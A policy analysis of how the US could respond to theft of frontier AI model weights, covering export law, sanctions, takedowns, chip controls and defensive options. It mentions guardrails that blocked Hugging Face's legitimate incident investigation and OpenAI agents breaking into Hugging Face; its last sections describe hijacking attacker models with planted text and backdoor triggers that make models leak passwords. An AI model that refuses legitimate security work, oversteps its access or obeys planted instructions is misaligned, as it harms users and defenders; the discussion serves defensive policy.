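Export controls require exporters to get a licence first, and companies comply because the government can fine them, jail their managers and cut off their supplies. An employee who is already risking ten years in prison by taking the weights has no reason to apply for a licence, and neither does a foreign intelligence service. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the June letter, notes that inspectors can check a weapon's serial number or visit the warehouse that stores it, but a model offered as a cloud service has no inventory or warehouse to check. A stolen copy on a hidden drive is even harder to inspect.

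This is a good argument that a licence requirement would not prevent a theft, but a weaker one that export law is useless afterwards, because a thief seldom works entirely alone. Others involved may include a courier, a broker, a hosting company, a bank, and eventually a business that wants to sell a product based on the model, and some of them have a great deal to lose.

### Charging whoever sent the weights abroad

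A person who wilfully violates the export regulations faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum prison term for stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors also have less to prove about the defendant's motives. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed over the timing of his intentions, but in an export case the offence is the export itself. If an engineer copied the weights in April for no clear reason and sent them to a forbidden recipient in October, his intentions in April would not matter.

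Attempting an illegal export is a crime, so agents could arrest an engineer at the departure gate, before the weights left the country. The government would not have to prove that the weights were a trade secret, so the developer's security measures would matter less.

Export-control penalties, however, apply only if the transfer broke a licence requirement. Under the rules at the end of November 2026, an engineer who sent the weights to an unlisted Chinese company could argue that he had not needed a licence. Encryption creates a smaller loophole. Since 2016 the regulations have not counted sending or taking technology abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the sender does not intend to store it in China or certain other countries. An engineer who flew to Paris with an encrypted drive might not have exported anything until he gave someone the key.

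American prosecutors have tended to prefer trade-secret laws in comparable cases, including those against Ding and against Peter Williams, who sold American hacking tools to a Russian broker. An export charge would be most useful alongside trade-secret charges when the evidence of a trade secret or of a foreign government's involvement was weak.

### Dealing in illegally exported weights

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, buy, store, use, finance, forward or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing that someone has violated, or is about to violate, the regulations in connection with it. It applies to foreigners as well as Americans. A broker who never accessed the developer's network could violate it by selling the weights, and a hosting company could violate it by keeping them on its servers. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation,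 so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

BIS has already used the prohibition to warn an entire market. In May 2025 it issued guidance that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, might have been made in violation of American export rules. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that BIS told buyers to check whether the designer had been authorised to transfer its production technology to the factory, and whether each later movement of the chip had been legal.

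BIS could do something similar for a stolen model. It could publish the developer's method for recognising the file and announce that it presumes any copy was exported illegally. A reputable data centre operator in Singapore or Frankfurt would then have a strong reason to delete the file, because its business depends on American chips and banks. A thief could retrain the model so that it no longer matched the published description, but buyers would still have been warned that a stolen copy was circulating.

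General Prohibition 10 depends on some other violation, so the repeal of 4E091 also weakens it. If the original export needed no licence, dealing in the copy breaks no export rule. BIS would first have to impose a new control. Any later unlicensed transfer would then be a violation, and the prohibition would apply to anyone who knowingly handled the copy after such a transfer.

### Whether weights posted without permission are "published"

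Technology falls outside the regulations once it is "published", which Section 734.7 defines as being available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. The section gives posting on a public website as an example, and does not require that the person posting the material have any right to do so. Read literally, this means that criminals could end export controls on a frontier model's weights by posting them on a public website. General Prohibition 10 would also stop applying to the weights, because it covers only items subject to the regulations.

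The government could reply that the weights still carry restrictions on further dissemination, because the developer never agreed to their release and might still have legal claims against people who passed them on. A court might also be reluctant to let a thief remove a control by violating it on a large enough scale.

The State Department, which runs separate export rules for military equipment, tried to settle the same question for those rules in 2015. It proposed to specify that posting military technical data without authorisation does not put it in the public domain. Critics saw the proposal as a restraint on free speech, and the department had not adopted it a decade later.

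Neither Commerce nor a court has publicly decided this question for model weights. The literal reading seems more likely to prevail, because the exclusion partly reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. But BIS could amend the rule, as it did in 2020 for files ready for making a gun on a 3D printer or similar machine. Under the amended section 734.7, those files remain controlled even after someone posts them online, though they are still easy to find. A similar exception for stolen weights would mainly influence companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government, and would do little to reduce the number of copies.

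Under the literal reading, a foreign intelligence service that had secretly stolen the weights could post them anonymously, and a company in its own country could then download them as public material. To treat that company differently from any other downloader, American officials would have to show that it knew of the theft or had the weights before they were posted.

### The Entity List

Once a foreign organisation is on the Entity List, nobody may send it the items specified in its entry, often everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, without a licence. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decide by majority vote. They need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, which is a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

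The US government has already used the Entity List to respond to alleged trade-secret theft. In October 2018, BIS added Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory-chip maker whose technology allegedly came from the American company Micron. American suppliers withdrew, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner suspended their joint work, and plans for its factory stalled. Prosecutors charged Jinhua a few days after the listing, and a federal judge acquitted it in February 2024.

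The case shows how much damage a listing can do without a conviction, and how unfair that can be to a company that a court later clears. The listing worked so well because a memory factory constantly needs foreign machines, parts and engineers. Someone with a stolen model needs little besides chips to run it on, and may already have them. Z.AI's experience suggests that a determined company can do a lot despite being listed. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the day after Anthropic turned off its models, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and advertised its "borderless access". They argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that each new restriction gives foreign customers another reason to choose Chinese models. That is a serious objection to the June letter, which cut off ordinary customers, but it applies less to a listing that would cut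 off only the buyer of a stolen model.

The government might not use the list against a Chinese company. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced broad new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American industry depends on. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of October, and Washington suspended the September rule for a year. By July 2026 BIS had added no organisations to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cited. A theft of frontier weights might be serious enough to end that restraint, but the president would have to decide that listing the company was worth another dispute over rare earths.

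### Sanctions

Export controls restrict what a person can receive from the United States, while sanctions can block his property. When the Treasury does this, American banks must freeze any of his assets they hold, and Americans may not do business with him. Foreign banks often refuse him as a customer too, because they fear losing access to dollars. Two sanctions powers could apply to a theft of weights.

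| Power | What officials must find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023 | A foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of Americans' trade secrets that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy | For companies, at least five penalties from a menu that includes frozen property, the Entity List and a ban on large US bank loans; for individuals, frozen property and a visa ban |
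| Executive Order 13694 (2015, since amended) | A person took part in harmful hacking of specified kinds, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial or private gain, or knowingly used secrets stolen this way | Frozen property and a ban on entering the United States |

The 2023 Act suits an insider theft better than the executive order does, since the thief need not have hacked anything. It also covers people who "benefited" from a theft, which could help after a public leak. Officials could find that a company benefited if it built a business on leaked weights it knew were stolen, even if the company had committed no trade-secret offence. The executive order fits a break-in better, but its trade-secret clauses concern commercial or private gain, so they suit a company that hires hackers better than a state that wants the model for its own spies.

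Officials can impose export controls or sanctions without a trial, and they can rely on classified evidence. That makes sanctions useful when intelligence agencies know who has the weights but cannot reveal how they know.

The government used both powers on 24 February 2026 against Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's hacking tools. The Treasury and the State Department sanctioned the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates, including an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. This was apparently the first use of the 2023 Act. Williams had sold to the broker for years and had pleaded guilty four months before the sanctions.

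Operation Zero closely resembles a broker who might sell stolen weights, and the action against it came too late to keep the tools from its customers. Zelenyuk works in Russia, where American sanctions already applied to much of the banking system, so further sanctions may have had little effect on him there. The affiliate in the Emirates was more exposed because it needed foreign banks. Sanctions are most likely to hurt a broker where its business has to use the ordinary financial system.

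Sanctions have less effect on governments. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan technology company for its part in the Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, and American agencies were still warning about the campaign that August.

A thief's customers might have another defence against sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many Treasury sanctions, does not let the president regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit raised this exception for Fable 5. If a court applied this exception to model weights, the government could still use the Act to freeze a broker's bank account, but it might struggle to punish someone merely for receiving the weights from him.

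### Bills before Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act would penalise foreign companies that copy American models. It was not law at the end of November 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it. The bill matters most for distillation, which the trade-secret statutes don't cover well. The 2023 Act already covers the theft of weights, so a new statute on weight theft would add most if it set a deadline for officials to decide on sanctions or required them to explain a refusal to impose them.

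The Remote Access Security Act faces the same deadline. It would give BIS clear authority over foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, and would settle much of the argument about the June letter. It would not apply to a thief who runs the weights on his own machines.

Neither bill would restore a licence requirement for closed weights, but BIS can do that without Congress. A narrow rule would be enough. It could cover only the most capable closed models, exempt the developers' own foreign staff and trusted cloud companies, and specify that weights posted without permission remain controlled. The administration rejected the 2025 rule mainly as a burden on American companies, and a rule with these exemptions would burden them little. With such a rule, prosecutors could bring a further charge against an insider, and BIS could use General Prohibition 10 against anyone who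 knowingly handled the stolen copy.

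## Whether the stolen model's spread and use could be limited

Containment means limiting who else gets the stolen model, who can run it, or how much harm it does, even though the thief still has a copy. The government can fail at one of these and still do well at another. After a public leak, for example, it could hardly stop people from copying the weights, but it could help hospitals and banks fix the flaws that hackers would use the model to find.

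### The Llama and Miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The post was a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another without a central server. CyberScoop reported that the link "quickly proliferated" and that several other torrents soon carried the model. An engineer compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found they matched.

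Meta did not deny the leak. On 20 March, 17 days after the first post, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice for llama-dl, a tool that downloaded the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the tool and its copies, 403 projects in all. The tool went offline, but the torrents kept working. That July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Meta had favoured openness before the leak, so it might have released Llama 2 this way anyway.

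In late January 2024, a user uploaded a Mistral model known as Miqu to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In most early tests it did at least as well as Mistral's best open-weight model. TechBriefly (2024) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark can identify whose copy leaked, but Mensch did not say whether this one had.

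Mistral left the model on Hugging Face. Mensch's only request, posted on the model's page, was that the uploader "might consider attribution". In the replies, in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user noted that people had already converted the compressed weights back to a larger format several times. Another was running the model on a server that cost $30 a month, and someone else had built a bigger model from it. miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, still listed the original files about a year later.

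Neither leak is a good test of how well an owner can stop copying, because neither owner tried very hard. Meta had already shared its model with many researchers, and Mistral's model was out of date. The developer of a frontier model would have far more reason to act quickly.

### What takedown notices can reach

Anthropic acted quickly on 31 March 2026 after it accidentally published the source code, but not the weights, of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that copies of the nearly 2,000 files appeared across GitHub within hours. According to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, GitHub first applied Anthropic's takedown notice to a network of 8,100 projects, and Anthropic then withdrew it for all but one project and 96 copies. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* counts more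 than 8,100 separate requests, but a single notice applied to a whole network is more consistent with how GitHub handled Meta's takedown. Either way, the takedown came too late to catch every copy, and it initially covered legitimate projects too.

Takedown notices work because American copyright law protects a website from liability for what its users upload, provided the site removes material promptly when the copyright owner complains. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the file unless the owner sues. GitHub, Hugging Face, search engines and cloud storage companies want this protection, so they usually comply. Many foreign sites don't depend on it, and a torrent has no central host to notify.

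A takedown notice also depends on a copyright claim, which may not hold for weights. Someone soon objected to Meta's notice in a GitHub post, arguing that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram made a similar claim to justify sharing the model built from Miqu.

Trade-secret law has no equivalent system of notices. The 1996 law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts probably also covers claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because Congress specified that the Act does not count as intellectual property law under other statutes. A federal court in Massachusetts reached this conclusion in 2018, in a case against the job-review site Glassdoor. Large American sites would very likely remove a stolen frontier model if the FBI asked, but they might have no legal duty to.

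A court order against the people who post the weights could also come too late. In 1999 a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs spread across the internet, and the film industry's licensing body sued people who had posted it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court accepted that a judge could order people not to publish a trade secret. But the next year a lower appeals court lifted the order in this case, because so many sites had copied the program that it was no longer secret.

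Websites could automatically block uploads of the stolen file by checking each upload's hash, a short code that identifies an exact file. But anyone who compresses or converts the weights, as Miqu's users did, creates a file with a different hash. A fingerprint based on the weights themselves would catch more of these versions, but checking every large upload this way would be much slower.

Size alone wouldn't stop the spread, since a household with a 100-megabit connection could download a terabyte in about a day.

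The developer could make genuine copies harder to find by posting fakes, as record companies did on file-sharing networks in the 2000s. Fakes might work better for a closed model than they would have for LLaMA, since outsiders have no official file to compare them with. Downloaders could still compare a copy's answers with those of the developer's service, so fakes would probably delay them by only days.

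These measures are most useful in the first hours, when few people have the file, and afterwards for keeping it away from ordinary businesses. The developer might get some warning if the thieves demanded money first. According to SiliconANGLE, one group stole a healthcare company's drug research and one of its models, then demanded money to keep them private. A frontier developer could use the time before such a deadline to ask the main hosting sites to block the file as soon as it appeared.

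### Thieves who want to keep the model secret

In the state intrusion case, the thief also has reasons to stop the weights from spreading. A foreign intelligence service that passed them around would give up its advantage over other countries and risk revealing the theft. Its government might fear what its own citizens could do with the model.

China's recent behaviour suggests that its government sees these risks. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or military targets. The draft could also restrict foreign use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Alibaba had just released its latest flagship model without the weights. If officials will not let Chinese companies export their best models, they would probably not let them publish a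 stolen American model that was better.

But the service might share the weights with favoured companies, which would increase the number of people who could leak them. A company could also distil the model and publish the result. Intelligence services themselves also lose secrets, as the NSA did to the Shadow Brokers.

Accusing the thief could therefore make the spread worse. Once everyone knew who had the weights, the service would no longer need to keep them secret to hide the theft. It probably still wouldn't publish them, because it would want to keep its advantage over other countries, but American officials who can't get the weights back should weigh this risk before they make an accusation.

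### How much hardware the thief needs

How many chips the thief needs depends on what he wants to do with the model.

An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. Mistral Large 4 would take up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That leaves 78 gigabytes for the data the model stores for each conversation while it answers, which is enough for only a small group of users. At half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 525 gigabytes and fit on four chips, with some loss of quality. The table compares this with what larger projects would need.

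| Use | H200 chips needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a small team | 4 to 8 | Half a byte or one byte per parameter |
| Serving 10 million people | About 1,900 | Each uses 10,000 tokens a day, spread evenly, and each eight-chip server produces 5,000 tokens a second |
| Training a new model in 90 days | About 32,000 | Training takes 10^26 calculations, and each chip manages 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 a second |

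A thief who only wants to use the model might not need AI chips. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its parameters for each token, so the computer has to read 52 gigabytes from memory per token. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could produce at most nine or ten tokens a second, or about seven words, which is faster than most people read. That is far too slow to run hundreds of hacking agents at once, but it could help one person with one project. Export controls on AI chips don't cover such a server.

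Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle as people find ways to run models on less powerful machines. After the LLaMA leak, Stella Biderman, a researcher at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using the largest version. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published code that ran the smallest version on a laptop. People have since compressed much larger models to fit on modest machines.

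### Whether chips are a chokepoint

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control of weights once they are published, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is chips. The argument for controlling chips, and checking who rents them, has four premises:

1. A stolen model is useless without suitable chips.
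2. The thief does not already have enough of them.
3. The United States and its allies control who can buy or rent more.
4. Sellers and cloud companies can recognise the thief, or what he is running.

If all four premises hold, the government can stop the thief from using the model even though he still has the weights. The first is true, but the table shows how few chips a thief may need. Whether the other three hold depends on the thief.

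China already has the chips to run a stolen model. A country with even a thousandth of America's AI chips could run one for its spies, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global risks, estimates that China has roughly a sixteenth of America's AI computing power. If the aim is to prevent any use, the second premise therefore fails for a state like China.

Chip controls limit how widely a state can use the model. Chinese companies would struggle to serve hundreds of millions of customers with it, or to train a successor, because those uses compete for scarce chips. The shortage would also limit how many hacking agents a foreign intelligence service could run at once, and a service running 100,000 agents would be much more dangerous than one running 1,000.

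Smuggling weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. According to 80,000 Hours, one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some under a made-up brand name. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,300 chips, enough for about 660 servers that could each hold a model of this size. But enforcement can help. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Smugglers have trouble moving tens of thousands of chips unnoticed, but they can easily move the eight needed for one server.

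Chinese companies have found it even easier to rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes renting as their largest route to American computing power and says the rules did not stop it. It reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. The November 2026 BIS regulation now restricts such rentals, but it is too new to judge.

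Cloud companies would have trouble detecting a stolen model running on their servers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train very large models. A thief who rented one server to run a finished model would not have triggered such a report. He would look like any customer running a large open-weight model, and cloud companies generally don't inspect what customers do on their machines. A company could search for the stolen file, but the thief could encrypt it or change it slightly.

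Criminals can also avoid identity checks by using someone else's account. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers suspect a Chinese-linked espionage group called UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model inside the cloud systems of organisations it had already hacked. This gave the group free computing power and hid its requests from commercial AI companies. In a separate case, an attacker used a stolen access token to set up high-performance AI chips at the victim's expense. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, reported a significant rise in this kind of theft in 2026, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article.

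In each case, a cloud company that checked the customer would have found a respectable company. The victim might still notice the cost, since eight H200 chips at $3 an hour each would add about $17,500 to a monthly bill. Cloud companies could warn customers about any sudden use of expensive chips, which would also protect them from ordinary fraud. But the criminals could move to another victim's account as soon as they lost access to the first.

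Chip and cloud controls could therefore limit the scale at which a thief uses the model. They could keep him from building a business on it or running a very large hacking campaign with it, but they could not reliably stop him from using it on a smaller scale. There is still a good case for tighter controls, because scale matters for some of the worst uses. It matters much less if the thief needs only a few good answers, as someone making a biological weapon might.

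### Weights that run only on approved chips

If a developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key out of a thief's reach, a stolen file is useless. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An engineer or intruder who controls that computer can copy the weights while they are decrypted.

Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The developer keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, which even the machine's administrator can't read. Before releasing the key, a separate system checks cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The developer can also restrict the key to a list of its own chips. A thief who copied the encrypted file to a server in another country would then be unable to decrypt it.

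In the insider case, this would defeat an engineer who only copied the file to a drive. He would also need to steal the key or change the approved software to leak the weights, and a developer can require several people to approve any change. In the state intrusion case, the hackers would need a flaw in the approved software or in the chip itself. Criminals who posted the encrypted file would have leaked nothing useful. If the developer had given encrypted copies to cloud partners, it could cut off a partner by refusing to issue keys.

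The technology exists but is still fragile. Nvidia introduced a version with its H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, and for large models the loss of speed can be small. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of servers with Intel's and AMD's protected processors. They extracted the secret keys that those processors use to prove they are genuine, and showed that this could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a bigger worry for chips in other companies' buildings than for those in a well-guarded data centre.

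Engineers who are still improving a model need to inspect and change its weights, so a rule that nobody may see them would slow their work. Developers could therefore protect a finished model more easily than the one they are training, which a foreign intelligence service would probably want most. No leading developer is publicly known to protect all its weights this way. A developer could not add this protection after a theft, because the thief would already have a readable copy.

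### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

The Shadow Brokers' leak is the best precedent for reducing the harm from a stolen digital weapon. One of the leaked NSA tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows file sharing to take control of a computer remotely, without its user clicking anything.

Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly because the NSA had warned it. When the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, Windows users who had installed the patch were already protected, but many had not installed it. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other health services. The US government later blamed North Korea.

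The warning probably prevented a much worse attack, even though the NSA never recovered the tools. Without the patch, every computer running an affected version of Windows would have been exposed on the day of the leak. But the warning did not protect people who could not or did not act on it. Some organisations still used old versions of Windows, and Microsoft did not offer a free patch for those until after the outbreak. In June 2017, more than three months after the first patch, the NotPetya attack used the same flaw and cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

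### What defenders could do about a stolen model

EternalBlue depended on one flaw, which Microsoft could fix. A frontier model can look for flaws in any program, so no single patch would make a stolen copy safe. The government would have to warn defenders about the model's abilities. It could tell them which kinds of software the model attacks well, which warning signs to look for, and that attackers might soon move faster than usual.

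Defenders would have one advantage they lacked in 2017, because the developer would still have the same model. The developer could use its copy to search widely used software for the flaws the thief would be likely to find, and report them to the companies that could fix them. A developer with a hundred times as many chips as the thief could search much further. But two runs of the same model can find different flaws, and an attacker may need only one that the defenders missed.

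The 2026 releases show that giving defenders early access to a model can work. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (Fortune, 2026). Mozilla can send an update to most of its users within days, but the maker of an old hospital scanner may take a year to approve one, or may no longer be in business.

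After a theft, the developer could give the model to many more defenders. Developers usually restrict a dangerous model because attackers might get it, and that reason is much weaker if attackers already have it. After a public leak, there would be almost no reason to keep the model from a hospital's security team. If only one foreign intelligence service had the weights, the developer would have to be more careful, because every new user is another way for the model to reach criminals. A security specialist told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies had probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The developer could reduce this risk by letting defenders use the model on its own servers without giving them the weights.

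It would also have to relax some of its safeguards for them. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to work out what had happened because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help it investigate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies argued in a July letter that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. The companies were defending open-weight models, which many of them make or sell, but their argument applies at least as well after a theft.

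Software updates can't protect against some uses of a stolen model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Defenders could ask companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, and health agencies could watch for unusual outbreaks. Both measures take time to set up and would help against other threats, so the government has good reason to start before any theft.

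Earlier leaks caused little visible harm, which is the strongest argument against preparing on this scale. After the LLaMA leak, a security researcher predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there were no documented cases. Their reply was reasonable in 2023, but LLaMA was an unfinished model that needed an expert to run it, and hackers have since used models in real attacks. Lawfare reported that one person used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. A frontier model without safeguards would be more useful to him than either of those models.

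### How fast a stolen model loses value

The thief's advantage shrinks as other people's models improve. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. 80,000 Hours says China's best models trail America's by six and a half months. If a thief stole a model two months after its release and the four-month lag held, anyone could download a model about as good two months after the theft.

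This makes the theft less valuable to a commercial or strategic rival, though the reduction is smaller if the developer had not yet released the stolen model, because the four months would start later.

The lag could also grow if companies stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba has already withheld those of one flagship model, and China's draft export rules could lead others to do the same. The American developers' campaign against distillation would also lengthen the lag if it succeeded, since the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by 80,000 Hours, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models.

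Average scores may also hide differences in hacking ability, which matters most after a theft. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before releasing them. An open-weight model could therefore match a stolen one on mathematics and programming but be much worse at breaking into networks. The thief's copy, stripped of its safeguards, could remain criminals' best available hacking tool for longer than four months. However, people can retrain an open-weight model to restore some of the hacking ability its developer removed. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, said that removing hacking-related material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is not perfect.

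Having a better model than the thief doesn't protect against every danger. If a stolen model can guide a person with little training through every step of making a dangerous virus, the developer's next model doesn't protect anyone from the virus. In that case the four-month lag is bad news, because it suggests that many more people could soon have the same help. Even if the ability will spread anyway, containing the stolen copy for a few months is useful if defenders use the time to prepare. The people protected from WannaCry had only a month between the patch and the leak, and another four weeks before the attack.

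### What the developer can still do

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described operations the company had disrupted on its own service over the previous eight months, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic had also shared information with the authorities where appropriate. It could do neither for misuse of a stolen copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that a joint paper by Microsoft and Nvidia made the same point about open-weight models, warning that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people have the weights.

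However, the developer knows the stolen model better than anyone. It could give the government its internal tests of what the model can do, including those run without safeguards. It could also publish a fingerprint of the model so that hosting sites and cloud companies could recognise copies. This would support any warning from BIS under General Prohibition 10.

Another option is to mislead the stolen model by planting text in the material it reads. In 2024 Dario Pasquini and colleagues built a system called Mantis that hid misleading instructions in a server's responses to an AI attacker. They reported that it worked against automated attacks more than 95 per cent of the time, by sending the attacking model into endless useless tasks or turning it against its operator's machine. The developer has the same weights as the thief, so it could search for text that confuses that model and give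 the text to companies to put on their servers. The thief could respond by retraining the model or filtering what it reads, but this would take time, and the thief would first have to realise what was happening.

A developer could also train a hidden weakness into the model before any theft, such as a secret phrase that makes it stop working. Research on malicious tampering suggests that this is feasible. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a trigger in a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and the altered model leaked a project's passwords when the trigger appeared. Researchers in another experiment planted a trigger by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. But the secret phrase would also disable the model for every paying customer. A disgruntled employee or a foreign service that learned it could shut down the developer's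 service for the hospitals and banks that relied on it. That risk seems too great for a safeguard that a thief might remove by retraining the model.
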